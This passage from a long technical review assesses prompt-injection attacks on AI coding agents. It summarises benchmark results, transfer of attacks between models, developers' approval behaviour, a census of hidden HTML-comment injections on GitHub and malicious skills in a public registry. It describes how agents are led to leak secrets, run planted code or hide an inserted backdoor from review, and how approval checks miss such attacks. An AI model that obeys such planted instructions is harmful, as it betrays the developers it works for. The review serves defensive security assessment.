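*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) independently varied the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the task. The attacker either had the model's parameters or could only query it. The attacker also either knew the exact task and its surroundings, including details such as file names, or had to write one text that would work for many tasks.

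They used AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent works with simulated email and files, bank accounts, travel bookings or team chat. None of these four settings involves programming. In each setting, they paired each of five ordinary tasks with each of four malicious goals, for 80 pairs in total. They planted the attacker's text in material the agent would read, such as an email. An attack counted as a success only if the simulated environment changed as the attacker wanted, for example because the agent sent a certain message.

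The white-box method, GCG, puts 30 tokens of gibberish around the malicious instruction and uses gradients to improve them. It looks for the text x that makes the agent most likely to reply with a sentence y agreeing to carry out the instruction:

best x = argmax P(y | context containing x)

When the attacker doesn't know the task, GCG optimizes one text over 18 practice pairs. The black-box method, TAP, has GPT-5 write candidate texts in ordinary language. GPT-5-mini scores the target's responses from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 then refines the best candidates. The researchers ran each search four times and tested each resulting text six times.

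| Target | Method | Attacker knows the exact task | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model | GCG (white-box) | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP (black-box) | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | TAP (black-box) | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The attacker with less access to Qwen3-4B did almost twice as well. Having the parameters can't hurt an attacker, who can ignore them and use TAP, so the difference must come from the methods. Gradients seem to have helped little. In two of the settings, GCG succeeded about 33 per cent of the time when the researchers chose its tokens at random, compared with about 25 per cent when they used gradients. TAP also benefited from a strong attacking model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the texts, TAP's success rate for unknown tasks fell from 45.2 to 10.7 per cent, below GCG's 24.1 per cent.

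Knowing the exact task made almost no difference. However, the attacker without this knowledge had practised on similar tasks, including some that were also in the test. The practice set contained no travel bookings. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP's texts worked nearly as well on travel tasks as on the others, but against GPT-5 they never worked on travel tasks. An attacker facing GPT-5 therefore needed to know what kind of work the agent did, but not the exact task.

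How much the attacker must know about the developer's task also depends on the attack's goal. A command to run a script can be the same whatever the developer is doing, but a subtly wrong answer has to fit the question. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested attacks that aim for something close to the right answer, such as an announcement with the wrong starting time. They describe the setting as black-box, but the model that writes the attacks receives the user's request, the relevant documents and a correct answer, much of which a real attacker would have to guess. On language tasks such as question answering, the success rate within three attempts was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than for attacks with fixed goals, depending on the target.

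In the INSEC attack, each comment used to plant a flaw in code normally targets one type of weakness. Jenko and colleagues therefore note that it helps the attacker to know in advance which type is likely to occur in the victim's project. If the project is public, the attacker can find out by reading the code and the issue tracker.

Hofer and colleagues assume that every attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and tools, so neither of their two axes covers the software around the model. Their results don't show how well an outsider would do against a private company tool. Xie and colleagues varied this knowledge in their simulations, and having it raised the average success rate by about 50 percentage points.

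### Moving an attack to another model

An attacker who can't get a model's parameters can develop the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. Hofer and colleagues took the texts that GCG had produced for Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models:

| Model | Texts made for one task | Texts made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original target) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
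| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The rates for Qwen3-4B are high because the researchers used only attack texts that had already worked on it at least once. But those texts mostly failed on models from other companies. A Qwen model almost 60 times as large was still fairly vulnerable, so model family mattered more than size.

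GCG's texts are mostly gibberish, and plain English might transfer better between models. The study didn't test whether TAP's plain-English texts transfer, but it found that texts claiming special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B and largely failed on GPT-5. It also cites a public competition in which 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen failed against every closed model.

Other attacks, including INSEC and TPIA, have transferred well from open models to commercial ones. They influenced how older models completed code, whereas the attacks in AgentDojo had to make an agent act against the user's wishes, which vendors train newer models to resist. Transfer may therefore be easier for attacks on code suggestions than for those on an agent's actions, but none of these studies compares the two on the same current model.

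Many agents let the developer choose the model, so an attacker may know the agent but not the model inside it. Xie and colleagues developed tool descriptions for agents running Claude 4 Sonnet, then replaced the model with GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average success rate fell from 87 to 26 per cent. On the simulated Copilot it dropped from 85 per cent to almost zero, but on Cline with GPT-5 it stayed at 95 per cent. A threat model that names only the agent is therefore incomplete, because the choice of model can determine whether the attack works.

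### Why tests grant the attacker full knowledge

Hofer and colleagues justify their assumption about the agent's design with Kerckhoffs's principle. Writing about military ciphers in 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. After a leak, changing a key is much faster than replacing a whole design.

Assuming that the attacker knows how a defence works is a good rule for testing it. Claude Code's source code leaked twice, and researchers have extracted the instructions of several other agents, so a vendor can't count on keeping its design secret. Testing against an attacker who knows nothing about a defence can also make the defence look stronger than it is. Hofer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each defence and bypassed 12 published defences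 with success rates above 90 per cent.

But giving the attacker full knowledge doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Someone who tested Qwen3-4B only with GCG would have measured a success rate of about 24 per cent and missed the black-box method that reached 45 per cent. A worst-case test has to include the best methods available, whether or not they use everything the attacker knows.

The results of such tests are also poor estimates of present risk, because they don't include the probability that an attacker has the knowledge. The simulations by Xie and colleagues show how much this can matter. If q is the probability that the attacker has a related version of the agent's instructions, the average success rate is:

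0.71q + 0.20(1 − q)

For a popular product whose instructions are online, q is close to 1 and the rate is about 71 per cent. For a company's private tool, an invented q of 0.1 gives a rate of about 25 per cent. Both rates assume that the developer has already connected the malicious tool.

The company should use the higher figure to decide whether the tool's defences are good enough, because a single leak could bring q close to 1. The lower figure is more useful for deciding which problems to fix first.

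### How AI reduces the skill an attack needs

An attacker also needs the skill to turn this knowledge into a working attack, and AI can now do much of that work. With TAP, GPT-5 writes the texts, and a search for one task took about 36 minutes on average. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), AI agents also carry out the research. The system proposes a reason the target might fail, states what evidence would disprove it, and tests it on an isolated copy of the target. It keeps the explanations that repeated tests confirm.

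The attacks targeted Claude Code and Codex, running three open-weight models instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's own. The attack system had information about the task and the publicly visible tools, but not about the model's internals, private instructions or safety logic. With one attempt at each new case, its attacks succeeded 47.0 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best of five other automated methods.

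That average combines very different situations. In one of the three test suites, the attacker is the user, and about 76 per cent of attacks succeeded. In another, the attacker can change only outside material that the agent reads, as in most attacks on developers, and about 23 per cent succeeded.

The system needed at most 100 trial attacks for each combination of agent, model and test suite. Its explanations transferred fairly well between models, because it writes a new attack from the explanation each time instead of reusing a fixed text. In the suite where the attacker is the user, explanations found on one model and used on another were on average 88 per cent as successful as those found on the target model. But all three models were open-weight, so this doesn't show that the attacks would transfer to the leading closed models.

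Mao and colleagues didn't test whether beginners could attack an agent this way. Their system relied on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on copies of the targets, and on automatic judges that reported whether each attempt had worked. A beginner could install a public product to practise on, but usually couldn't install a private company tool. The attacking model may also refuse to help. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, 37 per cent of the texts from GPT-5-mini were empty because of refusals, until the researchers changed their prompts and scoring, which reduced the share to 2 per cent.

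Beginners can also copy attacks that other people have published. On the third test suite, the suite's own published attacks did slightly better against both agents than the system's new ones. Automated research is probably more useful after a vendor blocks the known attacks, because an attacker can run the search again without understanding what changed.

Defenders can use the same research. Mao and colleagues designed repairs for the weaknesses they had found, and the attack success rate fell from about 76 to 35 per cent in the suite where the attacker is the user. But they tested the repairs with their existing attacks, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the repairs and adapts to them.

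## Judging what the developer must do for the attack to work

Even after planting the right text in the right place, an attacker may still need the developer to open the project, ask for something that leads the agent to that text, and accept the result. Researchers often carry out these steps themselves or disable them, as Liu and colleagues did with approval prompts in *Your AI, My Shell*, so an assessor has to add them back to the attack's prerequisites.

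| Step | Which attacks need it | What happens when nobody is present |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the project | Those that use project files, rules files or settings | An automated job opens it |
| Trusting its folder | Those that need the project's own settings or scripts to take effect | Whoever set up the job decided in advance |
| Giving a certain task | Those that use a file the agent reads or runs only for some tasks | The job repeats a fixed task, often a public one |
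| Approving a command | Those that run commands | The command runs, or an automated check decides |
| Accepting insecure code | Those that plant a flaw | The agent writes the code into a proposed change |
| Letting the code pass review and testing | Those that plant a flaw | Usually still necessary before release |

Few attacks need the developer to take every step. An attack that runs code along with a project's tests doesn't require anyone to accept insecure code, and one that uses a misleading comment to influence a completion tool doesn't require anyone to approve a command.

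A developer working on their team's own project opened and trusted the folder long ago, but could still refuse to trust a stranger's project. Good figures on how often developers refuse are lacking, though someone who has downloaded a project to use it has little reason to. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the check in Claude Code's automatic approval mode trusts the current repository by default. For users of that mode, opening a stranger's project may be enough to bring it inside the trust boundary.

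### How the task changes the risk

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the developer's request. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 real open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. Each project contains planted code that sends a secret from the machine to an attacker's server. In half of the runs, this code was in plain view in a file the task involves, and in the other half, that file only started a script hidden deeper in the project.

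The researchers then varied what an innocent developer controls: four tasks, four ways of wording the request, and three sets of standing instructions.

4 tasks × 4 wordings × 3 sets of instructions × 20 projects × 2 hiding methods = 1,920 runs

The agent was Codex running GPT-5.4, and it could take any action without asking for approval. An attack counted as successful if a server standing in for the attacker's received the secret. The researchers used a language model to judge from the record of each run whether the agent had warned the developer, and its judgments agreed well with those of human judges on a sample of 192 runs.

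| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The paper summarizes this as a difference of up to 4.5-fold, but 45.5 ÷ 8.6 is about 5.3. The 4.5 doesn't come from the runs without standing instructions either, where the rates were 44.7 and 4.4 per cent, a tenfold difference. The discrepancy has little practical importance because both 4.5 and 5.3 fall within a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio, which is 3.9 to 7.2 with about 480 runs for each task. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs for each task come from the same 20 projects.

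Running the tests is risky because it runs the planted code, whether or not the agent has read it. The published rates imply that the agent never read the poisoned test file in 44 of the 159 test runs without standing instructions, and that the attack still succeeded in 12 of those 44. The planted code is an ordinary program, so a developer who ran the same tests by hand would run it too. CIPR measures how often an agent fails to protect the developer. It can't show how much danger the agent adds, because it has no comparison group of people working without one.

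When the agent read the file, it gave a warning in 35.7 per cent of installation runs but only 11.3 per cent of test runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats a configuration file as something to inspect and a test file as something to run. However, they planted the code in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three, so the type of file changed along with the task. Comparing running tests with fixing a bug avoids this problem, because the code was in a test file both times.

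This arrangement also helps the attacker somewhat. Under the threat model, the attacker doesn't know the developer's task, yet the planted code is always in a file that suits it. A real attacker would have to guess, or plant code in both places and double the chance that somebody notices.

The wording of a request affected the attacks' success less than the task did. The researchers rewrote the requests in three styles based on real prompts from social media: chatty and vague, terse, and full of typing errors. Attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time with the plain wording, 20.5 per cent with terse requests and 26.5 per cent with typing errors. Even this small spread is probably exaggerated, because the researchers had tried 15 styles on part of the benchmark and kept the three with the most distinctive results.

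Zhu and colleagues explain the terse result in two incompatible ways. In one place they suggest that an agent with a vague request explores more and discovers the planted code. Elsewhere they describe a pair of runs in which the terse request led the agent to take 37 actions instead of 52, so it never reached the planted code. The second explanation fits the data better, because terse requests produced slightly fewer warnings than plain ones.

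### Why security instructions raised warnings but not safety

The coding assistants had either no standing instructions, ordinary skills and rules files from GitHub, or those same files with added security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code.

| Standing instructions | Attack succeeded | Agent gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary skills and rules | 25.5% | 10.1% |
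| The same, plus security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% |

A warning from the agent doesn't stop an attack by itself, because the agent may notice the planted code only after running it, or may mention the danger and carry on. The software around the model can block a command, but a rule in a text file can't. Zhu and colleagues conclude that warnings often came too late, and recommend that the software stop the agent as soon as the agent raises a warning.

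The extra warnings may still have prevented some attacks. The security rules raised the share of runs with a warning by only 4.7 percentage points, so the added warnings could have lowered the attack's success rate by at most 4.7 points. It fell by 3.2. With about 640 runs in each group, a fall of that size could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the extra warnings helped, and a developer shouldn't rely on them.

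The choice of agent made a larger difference. Without standing instructions, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 22.6 per cent of the time in Codex and 7.7 per cent in OpenCode, another open-source agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6 per cent, but the paper's inventory of runs lists no completed tasks for it in 610 attempts. Either the runs or the measurement went wrong, and an agent that fails its tasks may also fail to reach the planted code.

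### What an approval rate can show

CIPR's agents never asked for permission, but many agents do. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97 per cent.

Neither figure is the chance that a developer would approve an attacker's command. Most prompts are for harmless commands, which people ought to approve. If d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, then:

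overall approval rate = (1 − d) × P(approve | harmless) + d × P(approve | dangerous)

Suppose that 1 approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and that people approve 93 per cent of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate is then 92.9 per cent if they reject every dangerous command and 93.0 per cent if they approve every one. An assessor needs the probability that people approve a dangerous command, and can learn almost nothing about it from the overall rate.

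The overall approval rate also leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. The approval rate does show that users rarely refuse when prompted. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, so they are able to object, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

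To measure how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed.

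The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers may be more careful. The company also published the result to support making automatic approval the default. Still, this is the right quantity, and it allows a rough estimate of how often an attacker's command would run in an interactive session without the automatic check:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864 ≈ 0.90

The first term is the share of sessions with checks bypassed, and the second is the share of sessions with prompts, multiplied by the testers' approval rate. On these figures, human approval would stop about one attack in ten. With the automatic check, about 11 per cent of the commands would run.

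That 11 per cent depends heavily on the commands. In March, the check missed 17 per cent of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, but Anthropic had only 52 such cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The check also ignores edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that developers can review them later, so it cannot catch an attack that makes the agent write a flaw into those files.

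### What developers report about approving actions

Surveys give a less worrying picture than the experiment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, and one interviewee admitted that reading every request was impossible.

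Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21 per cent for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36 per cent for connecting to the internet or outside tools. An assessor should use the figure for the action that the attack needs, because the combined figure is too high for judging a particular attack.

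Someone writing a threat model also can't assume that developers who review an agent's code carefully will be as careful when approving its actions. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70 per cent compared with 43). This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, but the sample wasn't representative and the survey can't show what caused the gap.

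People outside software also approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without programming backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. In the group that could set permission rules in advance, the agent took 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and participants had approved 133 of them by hand.

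Part of the problem is that approval prompts can leave a command's effects unclear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in released products display a raw command on a single line. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear.

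How much an approval prompt helps therefore depends on how strange the attacker's command looks. In CIPR, a developer who had asked the agent to run the tests would see a request to run the tests. Reading it carefully wouldn't help, so adding approval prompts would probably reduce the 45.5 per cent very little. An unexpected search of the disk for passwords would be much easier for a careful reader to notice. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3 per cent of respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

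### Whether developers accept insecure code

An attack that plants a flaw in code works only if the developer keeps that code. The best-known experiments on this predate the wide use of coding agents. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students. Of these, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model (not the later Codex agent), and nobody had tampered with it.

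In the database task, 36 per cent of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7 per cent (one person out of 14) of those without it. Across all five tasks, the assistant's effect on security was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056) after adjustment for experience and training. People with the assistant were also more likely to believe their code was secure, which would help an attacker.

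Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested assistants that really were poisoned. They used the TrojanPuzzle method to train a model to suggest insecure code, and gave it to professional developers without mentioning the poisoning. Ten used it as a completion tool, ten used it to generate whole pieces of code from a description, and ten had no assistant. These are the shares whose finished code had each flaw:

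| Flaw | Poisoned completion tool | Poisoned code generator | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 30% | 80% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Command injection | 50% | 70% | 20% |

Nine of the ten developers with the code generator accepted its flawed database query, but nine of the ten without an assistant made the same kind of mistake, so the high acceptance rate shows no added harm on that task. Use of the weak encryption mode rose from 11 per cent without an assistant to 80 per cent with the poisoned generator, which is a large effect even in such small groups. The study had no group with a clean assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant at all.

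Developers accepted poisoned suggestions much less often from the completion tool (30 to 40 per cent, depending on the flaw) than from the generator (70 to 90 per cent). Yet when Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly students, respondents trusted completion tools more than generators, so stated trust is a poor guide to what people will accept. Security expertise didn't reliably protect developers either, as all four security specialists who used the generator accepted at least one poisoned suggestion.

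Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't involve an attacker. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers completed one security task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot, then running GPT-4o, helped them write working code but didn't significantly improve the code's security. Although the researchers had told all participants that security would be assessed, only two mentioned it in their prompts. Many didn't realize that their finished code was insecure.

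None of these experiments used an agent that changes many files by itself. With such an agent, the developer often sees a large finished change instead of one suggestion. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55 per cent of respondents found it difficult to review large changes or changes to several files, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. These answers suggest that the older experiments may underestimate how often developers would accept flawed code from an agent, but an experiment with planted flaws would have to confirm this.

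After the developer accepts the code, it may still have to pass automated tests and review by other people. In the same survey, 38 per cent said they relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code, and 21 per cent relied on another developer. Ordinary tests check whether a program works, so insecure code often passes them. One participant in the study by Perry and colleagues wrote tests for an insecure answer, saw it pass and submitted it. A security scanner or a reviewer looking for flaws is a more serious obstacle, and a threat model should state whether the project has either.

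### Interactive and unattended use

Permission prompts work only if somebody is there to answer them. Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file change and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. A team that wants to leave an agent unattended or run it in an automated pipeline has to grant permissions in advance or let software decide.

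If an assistant runs unattended without an automatic check, the attacker doesn't need anyone's approval. With an automatic check, unattended use may be safer at the approval step than a tired person clicking through prompts. In an interactive session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the developer after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. In an unattended run, the program stops instead, because there is nobody to ask. An attacker might still ruin the job by provoking refusals, but can't wear a developer down into approving an action.

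Such a check can greatly reduce successful attacks, but a test commissioned by Anthropic found that the benefit depended on the model. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automatic reviewer. For Anthropic's newest models, the average rate was 0.09 per cent without the check and zero with it. In some tasks tools returned text, and in others the agent worked in a browser through screenshots. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so attacks tailored to the newer models might succeed more often.

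Pipelines also remove the uncertainty about the task. Many run a project's tests whenever somebody proposes a change, and running tests is the task with the highest success rate in CIPR. On a public project, the attacker can often read the pipeline's settings to see exactly what it will do. But pipelines were running outsiders' code long before agents existed, and a well-designed one does so on a temporary machine without valuable secrets. The damage then depends on what the job can reach, which an assessor has to find out separately.

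Warnings are less useful in a pipeline because they may go into a log that nobody reads. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20 per cent of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. A warning should count as a defence only if it stops the job or reaches somebody in time for them to act.

Many teams still have a person review an unattended agent's changes before merging them. This review comes too late to stop an attack that runs a command, but it may be the only human step left to catch one that plants a flaw. The reviewer sees the finished code without having watched the agent read the text that led to it.

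## Comparing an attack with those recorded in use

After listing what an attack needs, an assessor next checks whether attackers have done anything similar, ideally comparing one prerequisite at a time. Criminals may never have used a paper's exact method, but if they often get the access the paper assumes, that part of its threat model is realistic. If no record contains anything similar, the assessor has to consider whether the attack would have been recorded if it had happened.

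| Kind of record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search of public content | Attempts, including failed ones | Private projects, and anything the search doesn't look for |
| Collection of malicious files | The methods of known campaigns | Campaigns that nobody has reported |
| Report by the affected company | How the attacker got in, and the harm | Whatever the company failed to notice, especially in early versions |
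| Security advisory | Which versions are unsafe | How the attacker got in |
| Published demonstration | That a method can work | Whether anyone uses it |

Researchers have demonstrated many attacks on AI coding assistants. Maloyan and Namiot catalogue 42 techniques according to their abstract, or 31 according to their list of contributions, but a technique's inclusion doesn't mean that criminals use it.

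### How the GitHub census found 43 attacks

The largest record of attempts is a census of text on GitHub that people can't see but agents can. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. These included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million in total. The rest came from GH Archive, a partial record of public activity, and went back to August 2025.

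The researchers first searched one month of items for 3,721 suspicious phrases. Automatic filtering left 123 candidates, but 116 of these were false alarms, often people discussing prompt injection. The researchers therefore looked for hidden text instead of suspicious phrases. They searched issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which GitHub does not display on the page but which remain in the raw text that most agents receive.

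| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Start with all issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with hidden text, apart from routine markers left by software | 4,902,477 |
| Keep those that a fast model flags as possibly aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| Keep those that a stronger model also flags | 13,141 |
| Remove text copied from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Keep those that human reviewers confirm | 2,281 |
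| Count the attacks among them | 43 |

The template step matters because GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into each new issue or pull request. Without this step, the researchers would have attributed the hidden text in 7,890 items to contributors when it came entirely from the project. Human review affected the attack count even more. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, about 24 times the final count.

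Nakibly and Babo counted hidden text as an attack if it was meant to make somebody else's agent act against that person's interests. Most of the other text was harmless. In 1,519 cases, projects were coordinating or instructing their own agents. Another 374 texts steered what an AI wrote, for instance with an instruction to review code in Japanese, and 345 were restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves.

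### Whom the attackers targeted

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 to get an agent to do a side job for the attacker, and 8 to forge an agent's verdict, for example that an issue had passed a security check. Eleven of the side-job attempts came from one account, which posted the same request in 11 of its own repositories in one day. Any agent that took on the work first had to star all of the account's projects, which would have given the account fake stars for free.

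Twenty-four attacks addressed an agent run by the project's maintainers: 17 targeted agents that sort new issues, 5 agents in automated build and test jobs, and 2 code reviewers. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers must have read those files. Excluding the 11 requests from one account raises the share of attacks aimed at maintainers' agents from 56 to 75 per cent, and the share naming real tools or fields from 21 to 28 per cent. So it is realistic to assume that an attacker has studied a public project's agent, although most of these attackers showed no sign of having done so.

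The attacks were also unevenly spread. Nineteen of them targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies, and Google's Gemini CLI project received four between March and August 2026. The average of one in 3.3 million is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a well-known project whose agent reads issues filed by strangers.

Only a few of the attacks resemble the planted flaws that many papers study. In one, a player of a small chat game opened an issue requesting a new command, which the owner's coding agent would implement. Hidden text in the issue asked the agent to make the command award the player a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review. The attacker wrote the hidden text in plain English, without any automated search for effective wording.

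### Replaying the attacks

To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 items to five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attack targeted. The tools were simulated, so models could request commands but nothing ran. They also gave each model the same items without the HTML comments. An attack counted as a success only if the model carried out at least part of the injected action with the comments present but not with them removed.

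Only one of the five models, OpenAI's small and fast GPT-5.6-luna, ever followed the attacker's instruction, and it did so in 8 of the 43 attacks (19 per cent). No attack succeeded once the researchers stripped the comments. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent already strips them, so an attacker targeting it would have to put the instruction somewhere else.

Seven of the eight successes were among the 17 attacks on issue-sorting agents, a success rate of 41 per cent. A small, cheap model is a natural choice for an agent that reads every new issue, so 41 per cent is more relevant to such an agent than 19 per cent, although 17 attacks is a small sample.

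The zeros are also uncertain, because an attack with a true success rate of 7 per cent would still produce no successes in 43 independent trials about one time in 20. The researchers recorded only one response per item, so they judged attacks with several steps on the first step alone. They also wrote their own short instructions for the models instead of using the projects' real workflows. The offline replay shows that some of these attacks could work, but not how often they worked in practice.

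Some attacks that failed still disrupted the work. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs with hidden text, compared with 6 without it. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop an agent from handling certain issues.

### What the census could not find

The census leaves out private projects, program code, rules files and anything written in plain view. It also contains few comments for its size, because by August 2026 GH Archive was capturing only about 2 per cent of GitHub's new issues. The researchers found no attacks in comments, but this is weak evidence that attackers avoid them. The models that screened the text may also have missed attacks, and the human reviewers saw only what the models flagged.

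The search of issues looked only for HTML comments, so it could have missed instructions written in invisible characters, a popular technique in demonstrations. The researchers did look for invisible characters in the README files (introductory pages) of the two million most-starred repositories. They found one instruction to an agent, which asked it to praise a contributor's work and wasn't an attack. This suggests the search of issues missed little, but maintainers write README files, so hidden instructions may be more common in issues, which strangers can write.

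The README files contained four attacks. The researchers found none in another 250,000 from newly created repositories, and concluded that attackers don't operate in obscure new projects. But at the rate found in popular repositories, a sample of 250,000 would contain only half an attack on average:

250,000 × 4 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5

Finding none is therefore quite likely even if new repositories are just as risky.

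It is also unclear how many of the 43 attacks came from criminals. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an exploit works. Nakibly and Babo kept these six because the services can receive real secrets, but they excluded 11 harmless tests that were clearly labelled or otherwise recognizable. Several attacks targeted projects that pay rewards for reported flaws. The accounts behind the attacks had a median age of 2.8 years, so most weren't throwaway accounts. Leaving out the six attacks and the 11 requests from one account would reduce the total to 26.

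### Malicious skills in a public registry

Skills provide a different kind of record, because researchers can collect the files that attackers publish. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public skill registry. Of these, 607 (86.3 per cent) impersonated a dependency by claiming that the user or the agent first had to install a trustworthy-looking program. Guo and colleagues describe prompt injection as nearly absent, with only 12 skills (1.7 per cent) trying to change the agent's goals, role or priorities.

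How rare prompt injection was depends on the definition. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues give one of these fake requirements as an example of prompt injection, because the skill's text gets an agent to download and run a program. Under a broad definition, many of the 607 might count. Whatever the definition, attackers in this collection mostly wrote a routine-looking installation step instead of telling the agent to ignore its instructions. Apruzzese and colleagues found a similar preference for simple tricks among phishers.

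The percentages don't measure how common each method is across all malicious skills. Guo and colleagues started from public reports and then looked for other skills by the same accounts, so their collection favours campaigns that somebody had already discovered. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81 per cent). The abstract describes the collection as dominated by a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency, but the analysis attributes only 247 skills (35 per cent) to it.

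Malicious skills that rely on instructions may also be harder to find. Guo and colleagues generated another 3,214 malicious skills to cover methods that were rare in the registry, and tested detection tools on the combined set. Cisco's scanner, using fixed rules, detected 46.9 per cent of attacks that used malicious code but only 18.7 per cent of prompt injections. If the people who reported the original skills used similar tools, they would have missed a larger share of the prompt injections than of the attacks that used malicious code.

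Attackers may also prefer code because it is more reliable. When Guo and colleagues tested their generated skills in an isolated environment, 94.5 per cent of those with malicious code passed, compared with 75.8 per cent of those with prompt injections. The real difference is probably larger, because a prompt injection also passed if the agent noticed it and refused.

A defence tested only on recorded attacks can look better than it is. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal detected 87.9 per cent of the skills from the registry but 21.6 per cent of the full set. Most of the full set is artificial, so neither figure shows how well the service would detect the next campaign.

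### Three incidents

Incident reports can show how an attacker got access and what harm followed. The coding assistant's role differed greatly across three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

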